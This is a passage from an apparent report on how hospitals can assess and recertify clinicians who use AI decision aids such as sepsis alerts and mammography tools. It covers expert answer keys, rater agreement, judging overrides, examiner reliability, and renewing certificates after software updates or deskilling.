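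The experts should therefore start with a list of the tool's known failures and choose the ones that matter in practice. They also need some instruction. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week study of a university team that was building a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts were central to the project, but they struggled to write evaluation criteria because they knew little about AI, and they grew tired of repetitive tasks. Examiners need to know at least what kinds of mistakes the tool makes, even if NIST is right that operators can manage without knowing machine learning.

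### Deciding the right answer

Domain experts are least needed for judging proficiency when a later test shows the correct answer. A data scientist can look up whether a biopsy found cancer as easily as a radiologist can. Sepsis has no such test, so doctors have to decide whether a patient has an infection, whether any organs are failing, and whether the infection is the cause.

*Discordant identification of pediatric severe sepsis by research and clinical definitions* found that doctors and a formal set of criteria often disagreed about which children in intensive care had severe sepsis. Of the 706 children identified by either, only 43% were identified by both. The criteria alone identified 268 and the doctors alone identified 137. A data scientist who treated the criteria as the truth would count an alert for any of those 137 children as false, and might then penalize a nurse for acting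 on it.

#### When the experts disagree

Doctors also give different answers. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, gave five written cases to 94 physicians, most of them intensive care specialists. For two of the cases, 49% diagnosed severe sepsis or septic shock.

Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

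A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two doctors each answer "yes" half the time, they will agree on 50% of cases by chance. If they actually agree on 63%, kappa is 0.13 / 0.50, or 0.26.

Rhee and colleagues found a kappa of 0.29 for agreement among doctors, which fell to 0.11 without one deliberately obvious case. Doctors who felt strongly confident about the definitions agreed no better than the rest. Their written explanations suggest that they knew the definitions but interpreted the patients differently.

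Other studies found more agreement. *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* reports agreement of 0.94 on a similar scale between two raters who sorted patients into septic and not septic. But two people working on one project may share an interpretation that 94 strangers don't, so a small panel can agree closely and still differ from the rest of the profession.

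These results are a good reason not to let one expert write the answer key alone, but a weaker reason to exclude experts. A data scientist would still have to choose a definition and would be less able to defend it. Physicians can also agree, as 96% of them did in calling the obvious case septic shock.

The panel can use disagreement to select cases. A trial run will show where competent people disagree, as with the Pap smear slides. But an exam that drops every disputed case will be too easy, so the panel could keep some and mark only the candidate's reasons.

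#### When the experts have seen the tool's answer

Expert examiners may share the automation bias they are testing for. If they see the tool's output before they decide on the correct answers, its mistakes can enter the answer key, and candidates who catch them will then lose marks.

More experienced people seem to resist wrong advice better. In the aneurysm study described earlier, false marks had no clear effect on the very experienced readers, but there were only three of them. The results from Dratsch and colleagues also make it unsafe to assume that senior examiners are immune to wrong advice.

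The simplest precaution is to hide the AI's output from the experts. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, two senior radiologists set the right answers for 229 CT scans without seeing the AI's results or the earlier readings. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third expert available if that failed.

It is unclear how much difference this makes. *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit* (Lopansri, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared several diagnoses of the same 249 patients. An outside panel agreed with the first doctor's impression at 0.58 on a version of kappa, and with the hospital investigators' final diagnosis at 0.79. The panel had seen that final diagnosis, which may have influenced its own. But the panel and the investigators also had test results that the first doctor lacked, so the gap doesn't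 measure influence alone.

*Digital Registrar* tested the effect more directly. Pathologists extracted facts from cancer reports, sometimes starting from an AI's draft and sometimes without one. The draft had almost no effect on agreement. But copying a tumour's size from a report leaves less room for persuasion than interpreting a scan, and hiding an output takes very little effort.

### Weighing how harmful each error is

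A data scientist without other instructions will probably count every error equally, but a clinician knows that a false sepsis alert may lead to unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics, while a missed case may lead to organ failure. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* makes a similar comparison between a novice, who may notice the tone or length of an AI's medical answer, and a clinician, who checks whether the answer got the urgency right.

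The consequences also change as treatment changes. In the dispute over the Pap smear exam, pathologists pointed out that candidates were losing points over a distinction that no longer affected the next step in a patient's care. Someone looking only at the slides and scores would not have known this.

Experts' priorities may reflect their own interests as well as the patient's. Readers in the aneurysm study overwhelmingly agreed that finding every aneurysm mattered far more than avoiding false alarms. But two radiologists said possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted. A panel of such radiologists might see almost no harm in an unnecessary follow-up scan that a frightened patient would consider harmful.

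Medical training also can't settle how much anxiety, pain or lost time is worth accepting to find one more cancer. Clinicians can estimate how often each outcome follows an error, but patients should help decide how bad those outcomes are.

### Judging whether an override was reasonable

In an invented case, a man of 84 with advanced cancer is in hospital for comfort care only, so staff treat his pain and other symptoms but no longer try to prolong his life. At three in the morning, an AI tool warns that he may have sepsis. The nurse dismisses the alert within a few seconds. He dies two days later, and the hospital's records show an infection and failing kidneys.

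A data scientist who compares alerts with outcomes would count the alert as correct and the dismissal as under-reliance. A palliative care nurse would first check the care plan. The standard response to sepsis includes repeated blood tests and possibly a move to intensive care, which this patient and his doctors had already ruled out. The nurse was therefore right not to start the usual treatment, even though the alert had correctly identified sepsis.

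*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* judges the software's alerts separately from doctors' decisions to override them. Its assessors first checked whether the software had followed its own rules when it displayed an alert. They then read the patient's record to decide whether the doctor had been right to override it, so an alert and its override could both be appropriate.

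Cases like this can distort a nurse's score. Suppose a nurse receives 50 correct alerts from the tool in a year and dismisses 10, an under-reliance rate of 20%. If six of those ten patients were receiving comfort care only, and no other patients were, excluding those six lowers her rate to 4 out of 44, or 9%.

The hospital needs an expert even if it improves its data. If the care plan is a field in the electronic record, the hospital should have a programmer exclude these patients automatically, but someone has to know that the field matters. The patient's wishes may also appear only in a doctor's typed note, or in a conversation that nobody has written up yet.

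Even with a comfort care order in place, the expert shouldn't automatically judge the nurse's dismissal of the alert reasonable. The infection may have made the man feverish or breathless, and comfort care includes relieving both. A proficient nurse would go and look at him, and might call the doctor about his symptoms. The examiner should also check that the order existed when the alert appeared. If a doctor wrote it the next morning, the nurse may have dismissed the alert out of habit and been lucky.

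Experts also need to investigate why clinicians dismissed other alerts. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* said they bypassed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment, interrupted urgent work or concerned a patient whom colleagues were already evaluating for sepsis. Some were not on the patient's main care team. A log might record all these dismissals the same way. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed medication alerts from software that didn't record why doctors had overridden them. They included a "nondecidable" category because an override can be hard to judge without knowing the reason for it.

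#### Experts who excuse too much

Professionals who judge their colleagues' decisions to override AI can protect one another. An examiner can make almost any dismissal sound reasonable by calling it "clinical judgement". Some examiners may also share their colleagues' distrust of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looking for early cancer in the oesophagus disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI agreed with it.

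Hospitals already have ways to limit favouritism. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* used 67 experienced doctors to decide whether patients' deaths had been avoidable. Each doctor reviewed deaths only at hospitals with which they had no previous connection. They had a day's training, written guidance and a structured form, and discussed every possibly avoidable death with an expert reviewer.

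This protects against loyalty to colleagues and employers, but the reviewers were all doctors and might still be loyal to their profession. To check for that, an organizer could include a few overrides that an outside panel has already agreed were bad, and see whether the examiners excuse them. The examiners should also have to name the fact that justified each override, because an outsider can check "the patient had a comfort care order from Tuesday" much more easily than "she used her judgement".

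Examiners should come from the candidate's own profession. A doctor judging a nurse's decision may not know how many other patients she had that night, or what hospital policy allows her to do without a doctor's order.

### Defining minimum competence

A data scientist can calculate when an operator makes a tool's results worse, as in the earlier example where the operator had to catch more than 45% of the tool's errors. That calculation gives a minimum standard, but it doesn't establish what patients should be able to expect from a newly qualified radiologist. Domain experts have trained and supervised such people, which is why experts using the Angoff method imagine a barely competent candidate.

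However, experts differ a lot in how strict they are. *Pass/fail decisions and standards* (Homer, 2022) analysed 442 sittings of a British exam for doctors who trained abroad. Candidates go through 18 short practical tasks, called stations, with a different examiner at each. Differences in examiners' strictness accounted for 16% of the variation in station scores, and differences in candidates' ability for 11%. Most of the rest had no identified cause.

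At any one station, then, the choice of examiner mattered more than the candidate's general ability. The exam still works fairly well because strict and lenient examiners partly cancel out over 18 stations. Test specialists measure this with a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in final scores that reflects real differences between candidates. Homer's variance figures give

reliability = 0.685 / (0.685 + 0.030 + 5.318/*n*)

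where *n* is the number of stations. The 0.685 is the variance due to candidates, the 0.030 is the variance between sittings, and the 5.318 combines examiners, stations and everything unexplained.

| Stations | Reliability against a fixed pass mark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.43 |
| 18 | 0.68 |
| 38 | 0.80 |

Homer reports a higher figure, 0.75, for the 18-station exam when the aim is only to rank candidates. A certificate depends on a fixed standard, so the lower figure is more relevant. A hospital that watches each radiologist use its mammography aid on six occasions, with a different examiner each time, shouldn't expect much precision if its examiners vary as much as these did.

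An examiner's strictness hardly matters for seeded errors with a known right answer, because a computer can mark whether the candidate accepted the output. Examiners' time is better spent on what a computer can't mark, such as the candidate's reason for overriding the tool.

Choosing examiners by seniority or specialty may not help. *Variance due to the examination conditions and factors associated with success*, from the Paris-Saclay medical school, found that differences between examiners seemed to depend more on individual behaviour than on status, position or specialty.

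### Making experts' verdicts more consistent

#### Several raters

Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, asked 30 physicians whether medical care had caused the bad outcomes in 319 case reports. The task resembles judging an override, because the reviewers assessed a colleague's past work with no definitive answer to check against. Although all 30 had received standardized training, the strictest reviewer blamed medical care in 68% of cases and the most lenient in 7%. The median kappa between pairs of reviewers was 0.26.

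Combining reviewers' opinions helped a great deal. Care was to blame in an estimated 48% of cases, so the odds that it was to blame in any one case start at about 0.9 to 1. Forster and colleagues estimated that an average reviewer recognized 64% of the cases where care was to blame and wrongly blamed it in 17% of the others. Each reviewer who blames care therefore multiplies the odds by 0.64 / 0.17, or about 3.8.

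| Reviewers who all say "yes" | Chance that care was to blame |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 98% |

To be at least 95% sure whether an override was reasonable, a hospital needs three reviewers who all agree, or more if one dissents. That certainty also depends on how common unreasonable overrides are. If only 10% of a nurse's overrides were unreasonable, and all three reviewers judged one of them unreasonable, there would still be about a 14% chance that it was reasonable.

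This calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Three doctors who have all seen the same misleading output, or who all want to protect nurses from blame, provide much less information than three independent reviewers would. Forster and colleagues also had no definitive answers to compare against, so they estimated the reviewers' accuracy from their patterns of agreement. This method can't detect a mistake that most of the reviewers share.

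Adding raters improves reliability less when a single rater is already fairly consistent. In *Faculty-supervised AI-supported BOPPPS-CBL and performance on a simulated neurological-emergency assessment*, the average of two assessors' scores had a reliability of 0.82. The standard formula for combining raters gives an estimated reliability of about 0.69 for one assessor and 0.87 for three. Two assessors may be enough to observe a routine task, but a decision to refuse someone a certificate justifies a third.

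#### Scoring guides

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. For each judgement, a physician decided whether an AI's answer to a health question met one written criterion. Even with such a specific task, physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, compared with 16% between examiners in Homer's exam. The tasks were very different, but a yes-or-no question probably leaves less room for personal standards than that exam's 12-point scale. "Did the candidate open the earlier mammograms before dismissing the alert?" is therefore a better item than "Rate the candidate's care from 0 to 12."

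Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the case lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medical question itself was uncertain. This is encouraging because an examiner can add a missing care plan or reword an unclear question, but such gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

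A detailed form can also hide differences in strictness. Homer (2023), in *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, found that examiners' strictness explained 34% of the variation in detailed scores after accounting for the overall grade they gave. So two examiners who both consider a candidate "satisfactory" may award quite different marks.

#### Practice on the same examples

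Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023), in *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, found a way to compare examiners who never see the same candidates. They filmed several medical students during an exam at two hospitals and asked all the examiners to score the same videos. The most lenient group of examiners would have given a student of the same ability 6.9% more than the strictest group.

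Correcting for this moved 27% of the students up or down the ranking by at least a tenth of the class, but it changed only one of 126 pass/fail results, probably because most students were too far from the pass mark. Examiners completed only 47% of the video scoring, so the correction is uncertain. Hospitals that share an exam for an AI tool could use screen recordings in the same way.

Training can help too. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites a study in which a brief training programme for grant reviewers raised agreement from 0.61 to 0.89. But Forster's reviewers also had training and still disagreed widely, so an organizer should measure agreement after the training.

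#### Blinding

Hiding a candidate's name and employer should make favouritism harder, although little evidence suggests that blinding changes expert verdicts in general. *An overview of methodological approaches in systematic reviews* reports no overall difference between blinded and unblinded reviewers who rated the quality of medical studies. Those reviewers had less reason for loyalty than someone marking a colleague, so the result may not apply to proficiency assessments.

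Hiding the patient's outcome is probably more important when examiners judge an override. An examiner who knows that the man with the sepsis alert died may find the nurse's decision careless. The examiner should first see only the information the nurse could have seen when making the decision.

### What the rest of the panel adds

#### Data scientists

Data scientists can find failures that no clinician sees often enough to notice. Suppose a sepsis tool is right for only 45% of patients with weakened immune systems, who make up a tenth of the total, and for 95% of all other patients. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* recommends checking such groups separately and watching for drift in performance after a hospital starts using the tool.

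A computer can do the first part of this work by flagging possible problems. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives the example of an automatic warning when accuracy differs by more than 10% between groups of patients. Data scientists, clinicians and ethics experts then decide together what the warning means. The software might have become worse, or the hospital might have started admitting sicker patients.

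Many hospitals don't have this information. People interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* said that most institutions' monitoring of their AI tools was ad hoc. One senior informatics doctor recalled an early rule of checking a tool at least once a year. An exam panel may find that nobody has a list of a tool's recent failures, and it will then have to run the tool on old cases before writing the exam.

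#### Test specialists

Experts may agree closely about each performance and still run an unreliable exam. *Evaluation of the objective structured clinical examination* covers six years of a practical exam in nuclear medicine. In 2023, the correlation between paired examiners' scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.87 at the five stations, but the consistency of results from one station to another was only 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A doctor who did well at one station was hardly more likely to do well at another. Consistency may also have been low because the candidates were too similar for the exam to separate them.

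*A brief peer-assessed OSCE for evaluating undergraduate abdominal ultrasound training* reached a similar conclusion about an exam with only two stations. The examiners agreed moderately to well, but the scores were not reliable enough for important decisions about individuals. A panel of clinicians might be satisfied with that agreement, but a test specialist would ask for more cases.

#### Human-factors researchers

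Human-factors researchers study how people work with equipment, and they can find causes that are missing from both the log and the operator's account. Clinicians who used the sepsis system described earlier had to leave the alert to review a patient's record, so someone watching them would see that a nurse who closes it may be about to check the patient carefully. In the children's unit, some alerts repeated because nurses hadn't completed a second form as the software required. Retraining the nurses is one remedy, but a simpler form might work better.

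#### Patients and other affected people

NIST recommends that teams include people with "lived experiences" and that organizations regularly consult groups whom a system may affect. Patients can tell an examiner that an unnecessary needle matters to someone who is dying, or that a woman would rather have three false alarms than one missed cancer, but they can't judge whether an alert was medically correct.

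They could also help score some tasks. In *Investigating the Use of Simulated Patient Ratings in Objective Structured Clinical Examinations*, actors who played patients rated medical students' communication and empathy, while physicians scored the same consultations. Similarly, an actor could judge how clearly a radiologist explains why they disregarded the AI. Actors are easier to schedule than patients, but most haven't lived with the illness.

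#### An AI model as examiner

A hospital might want an LLM to do some of the marking, since experts are expensive and tire easily. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), which used models that are now old, found that an LLM's agreement with experts varied between dietetics and mental health, and from one question to another. In the data Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, GPT-4.1, also no longer new, agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

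An LLM could reasonably check whether a candidate's written reason mentions the care plan. Using it to judge whether the override was justified is riskier, because an LLM that makes the same mistakes as the tool would mark down candidates who correctly overrode the tool. Doctors should at least mark a sample of the same answers without seeing the LLM's scores.

### A proposed division of labour

| Job | Who decides | Who helps | Main safeguard |
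|---|---|---|---|
| Choose realistic cases | Domain experts | Data scientists list failures and weak subgroups, and human-factors researchers describe working conditions | Competent operators try the cases first |
| Decide the right answer | A definitive test if there is one, otherwise at least three domain experts | Data scientists find missing records | Experts don't see the tool's output |
| Weigh the harm of errors | Domain experts and affected people together | Test specialists turn the weights into marks | The panel records its reasons |
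| Judge overrides | Experts from the operator's profession, including some from another employer | Human-factors researchers reconstruct what the operator saw | Examiners don't know the outcome at first |
| Define minimum competence | Domain experts | Data scientists calculate the floor, and test specialists run the procedure | The panel sees trial results before it decides |
| Check the exam and watch for drift | Test specialists and data scientists | Domain experts explain unexpected results | Someone outside the panel can order a review |

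A small hospital won't have all these people. It could borrow most of them from a university or share a panel with other hospitals, but it should keep a local clinician who knows how its staff work. The laboratory assessors described earlier fill several of these roles at once, which is cheaper but leaves nobody else to notice their mistakes.

#### Testing the division on a power grid

Electricity grids are a good test case because the operators are engineers and a wrong decision can affect a whole region. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes how these engineers use their own expertise, live and forecast data, and simulations to choose a remedy for problems such as overloaded lines.

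Suppose an AI tool recommends rerouting power to relieve an overloaded line. The operator refuses because a storm is coming and the change would leave a hospital dependent on one exposed line. She reduces a power station's output instead, which costs more. A simulation later shows that the AI's plan would have relieved the overload, and her refusal is logged as under-reliance. As with the comfort care patient, only someone who knows the work can see why she was right.

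The table's entry for the right answer needs changing. A simulator can calculate whether a plan would have overloaded another line, so the panel needs fewer expert votes on that point. But several plans may be acceptable, and experts still have to decide how much risk or extra cost is reasonable. The panel should therefore approve a range of answers for each case.

The scoring may also have to change when a tool doesn't give a single recommendation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, an AI tool in a grid control room that gives operators evidence for and against several options. Because operators have no single output to accept or reject, an examiner can't calculate over-reliance and under-reliance in the usual way. Experts would have to rate the chosen option and the operator's reasons, so differences in strictness between experts would matter more than in a mammography exam.

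Independent examiners would be harder to find, because only one or a few companies may run a country's high-voltage grid. The panel could invite engineers from a neighbouring country, but they would need time to learn the local network. The people affected are also harder to identify than patients. A power cut affects hospitals, factories and households differently, so the panel would probably need a representative of each to decide which errors matter most.

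## How long should a certificate last?

A certificate records how well someone used a tool on the day of the exam. It can go out of date when the tool, the patients or the setting changes, or when the operator's skill fades. An expiry date deals only with slow changes, and an update to the tool can make a certificate out of date overnight.

### When the tool changes

Operators learn from experience in which cases they can trust a tool, but an update can introduce errors in those cases. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

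An update that moves a tool's errors to cases operators have stopped checking does the most harm to the operators who knew the old version best. Suppose the old version made 50 errors in 1,000 cases, all on younger patients, and the doctor caught 70% of them, so 15 got through. The new version makes only 20 errors, but all are on elderly patients, whose predictions she no longer checks, so all 20 get through. A less careful doctor who had caught only half of the old errors would have let 25 through and would benefit from the update.

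Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with an online game in which workers decided whether objects were defective, using recommendations from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also get the correct answer without the AI, but earned nothing for it. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers did better if the update only removed errors, but if it brought new ones, they did worse than with the old AI until they had learned the new pattern of errors.

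The workers learned the result after every round. Radiologists may wait years to find out, so they could take much longer to adjust.

Less obviously, an update to software for ranking patients can lower the rank of patients about whom it adds no information. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated an update that added laboratory results to a model for emergency patients. Patients who had not had laboratory tests dropped down the list. An alert list of the riskiest 20% included 4.2% of the untested patients who were later admitted, compared with 18.8% when the researchers retrained the model on the old kinds of data. Overall, the updated list still included more of the patients who were later admitted.

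No clinicians took part, so the study doesn't show how many would have noticed. It does suggest that retraining staff isn't always the best remedy, because setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results recovered most or all of the loss with almost no drawback.

#### Do operators notice an update?

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify faces in historical photographs using facial recognition software that switched at random between an old model and a much better one. When asked whether the model had changed since the previous photograph, people were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They found 62.6% of the correct matches in the search results with the better model, compared with 56.1% with the old one, but the matches they chose were no more likely to be right.

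In a second study, ten regular users knew that a new model was available but not how it differed. They formed conflicting theories about it, and some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time. Telling operators only that the model has been updated may therefore leave them unsure what changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which people often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse.

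Experience may be slow to correct a mistaken view of an AI's accuracy. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) analysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who learned each time whether an AI had been right. In 67.3% of cases, they then gave exactly the same estimate of its future accuracy as before. The researchers warn that some people may have changed their minds slightly but rounded to the same number, so the result doesn't prove they learned nothing.

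*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Security Commission on AI, advises retraining operators when developers revise a model. The results of the game support this advice for updates that introduce new errors, but workers benefited without retraining from an update that only removed old ones.

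A hospital can tell the two kinds apart by running both versions on the same archived cases. Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version is right on 900 of 1,000 mammograms and the new one on 930, but the new one gets 30 of the original 900 wrong. The score is 870 / 900, or 96.7%. The hospital should show radiologists those 30 mammograms before the switch. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) offers a similar measure for models that rank patients.

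### When the patients or the setting change

A certificate can also become outdated when neither the tool nor the operator has changed. In the earlier mammography example, 8% of alerts were correct in a clinic where 1% of women had cancer, and 50% were correct where 10% had it. A radiologist who moves from the first clinic to the second may keep treating most alerts as false and dismiss real cancers.

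The employer knows about some of these changes in advance, such as a new scanner, a new group of patients or a radiologist's transfer. Each should prompt a short briefing on how often alerts are correct in the new setting, and a test if the aid makes different mistakes there. Gradual changes are harder to spot, so someone has to compare the cancer rate and the number of alerts with the figures from when the radiologists took their exam.

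### When the operator's skill fades

The main evidence for deskilling, the loss of unaided skill after regular use of a tool, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, when doctors were getting used to the tool.

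The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

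This study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics working without AI over the same months, so other changes that winter could explain some or all of the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have been more rushed, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The biggest drops were at the two centres with the highest starting rates, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

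Detection *with* AI in the second period was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% that doctors had achieved without it. Both second-period figures could be lower because clinics were busier, patients were healthier or doctors had become less attentive in general, and the gap between 28.4% and 25.3% may be chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Sánchez calls the result a signal that needs further testing. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

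#### Contrary findings

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and found no significant loss of unaided skill.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
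| Pedersen and colleagues: experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The percentages measure different things. The Polish study counted patients with adenomas of any size. The Norwegian study counted only patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller growths.

The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the tool is gone. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian study could also have missed a real decline, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

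*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at one centre in Japan that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study included 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection rates without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates kept improving. However, the experience doctors gained over the three years could have hidden some deskilling.

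A letter in reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the Japanese data, doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study wasn't randomized, so this is only one possible explanation, but the finding means that a steady adenoma rate is not enough to show that doctors are still finding the growths that matter most.

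Together, the colonoscopy studies justify checking unaided skill from time to time, but they don't establish whether that skill fades in most people or how quickly.

### Why unaided skill matters, and what it costs to keep

When a mammography aid gives a cancer a low score, the radiologist can correct the error only by finding the cancer unaided. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, warns that errors become more likely when operators don't have to stay actively engaged.

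Results with the tool switched on can hide a large loss of unaided skill. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer. The aid flags 900 of them, and the radiologist accepts 855 of those alerts. Working unaided, the radiologist would find 80 of the 100 cancers the aid misses. If she sticks to nine in ten of those findings when the aid disagrees, she catches 72. Together they detect 92.7% of the cancers. If her unaided detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, they still detect 90.9%, so an employer looking at the joint results would see a drop of less than two points. The true figures would depend on how hard the missed cancers were to see.

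The most direct way to preserve the skill is to work without the tool on some days, but patients would then lose some of its benefits. In the Swedish MASAI trial, described by Sánchez, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. If a programme with those results screened 100,000 women a year and read a tenth of the mammograms without AI, it would lose a tenth of the time saved and find about 14 fewer cancers at screening.

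Using archived cases avoids that harm and takes about three hours per 100 mammograms. Recording a first reading before the aid's output appears takes even less time, but it may not be the same as working alone. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors became worse at finding cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support. A session with the aid switched off is therefore a better test than first readings, though first readings are useful in daily practice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also proposes occasional cases without AI to measure what clinicians can still do alone.

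### Four ways to time a renewal

| Renewal is due | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| After a fixed time | Simple, and can pick up gradual fading | Ignores an update released the day after the exam |
| When an operator handles too few cases | Identifies people who rarely use the tool | A busy operator can repeat the same mistake all year |
| After a new software version | Responds when errors may have moved | Ignores fading skill and new patients, and depends on notice from the developer |
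| After poor results at work | Reflects real decisions, whatever the cause | One operator may meet too few errors to measure |

People who read Pap smears take a yearly exam and pilots take recurrent checks, but the colonoscopy studies don't point to a particular interval for retesting. If the drop in the Polish study was deskilling, it appeared within about three months, long before a yearly exam would have found it. A rule based on case numbers rather than dates should count aided and unaided cases separately, because a radiologist could read thousands of mammograms with the aid and hardly any without it.

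#### A fixed imaging tool

For the mammography aid, a new software version should be the main reason to review a radiologist's certificate. The hospital runs each new version on its mammogram archive before installing it. If the outputs don't change, certificates stay valid. If the new version makes a few new errors of a familiar kind, radiologists study them. If it fails in a new way, such as missing cancers in dense breast tissue, radiologists take a short test on those failures before using it on patients.

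A yearly test, taken partly with the aid on and partly with it off, would check for gradual loss of skill. One year is a practical interval, and the hospital should shorten it if scores fall from one test to the next. Radiologists who have been away for months should take the test when they return.

#### A general chatbot

A certificate tied to one version of a chatbot would soon be out of date. If the model changed four times a year and each change required a two-and-a-half-hour exam, a hospital's 200 doctors would spend a total of 2,000 hours a year on exams.

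A certificate for one task, such as checking summaries of patients' records, would last longer, because most of that skill carries over from one model to the next. Before switching models, the hospital has the new one summarize a fixed set of old records, and clinicians look for new kinds of error. Suppose the old model tended to leave out allergies, while the new one includes them but sometimes confuses past and current medicines. Doctors who have learned to check only the allergies need to see examples of the new mistake. They need another exam only if a trial shows that they still miss it.

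This works only if the hospital knows when the model changes. It should ask the supplier for advance notice and, if possible, the option to stay on the old version while it runs its checks. If the supplier gives no notice, the hospital can run the same records through the model every week and look for a sudden change in the summaries, though a chatbot's answers also vary by chance. A calendar rule is still useful, because doctors may gradually stop looking for errors as better models make fewer of them.

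### Following operators after the exam

For each case, an employer needs to record the software version and its threshold, whether the tool was on, the operator's first decision, the tool's output, the final decision with a reason, and the eventual outcome. The first decision matters because an operator's agreement with the tool doesn't by itself show reliance on it, as *Who Should I Trust* (2023) also notes. The employer also needs a list of who holds a certificate for which version, and must keep all these records until the outcomes are known.

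The records should include how difficult each case was. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that harder cases are likely to receive more AI support, so a clinician who uses the tool heavily and then does badly may have had harder cases.

Even perfect records would contain too few missed cancers to judge one radiologist by. A radiologist who reads 480 mammograms a year, about the US minimum, gets around 48 wrong outputs from the example aid, nearly all of them false alerts. If 1% of the women have cancer, the aid misses one of the radiologist's cases about every two years, so seeing 20 missed cancers would take about 40 years. Cancers found between screenings are also rare. The AI group in the Swedish trial had 1.55 per 1,000 women, which is less than one a year for this radiologist.

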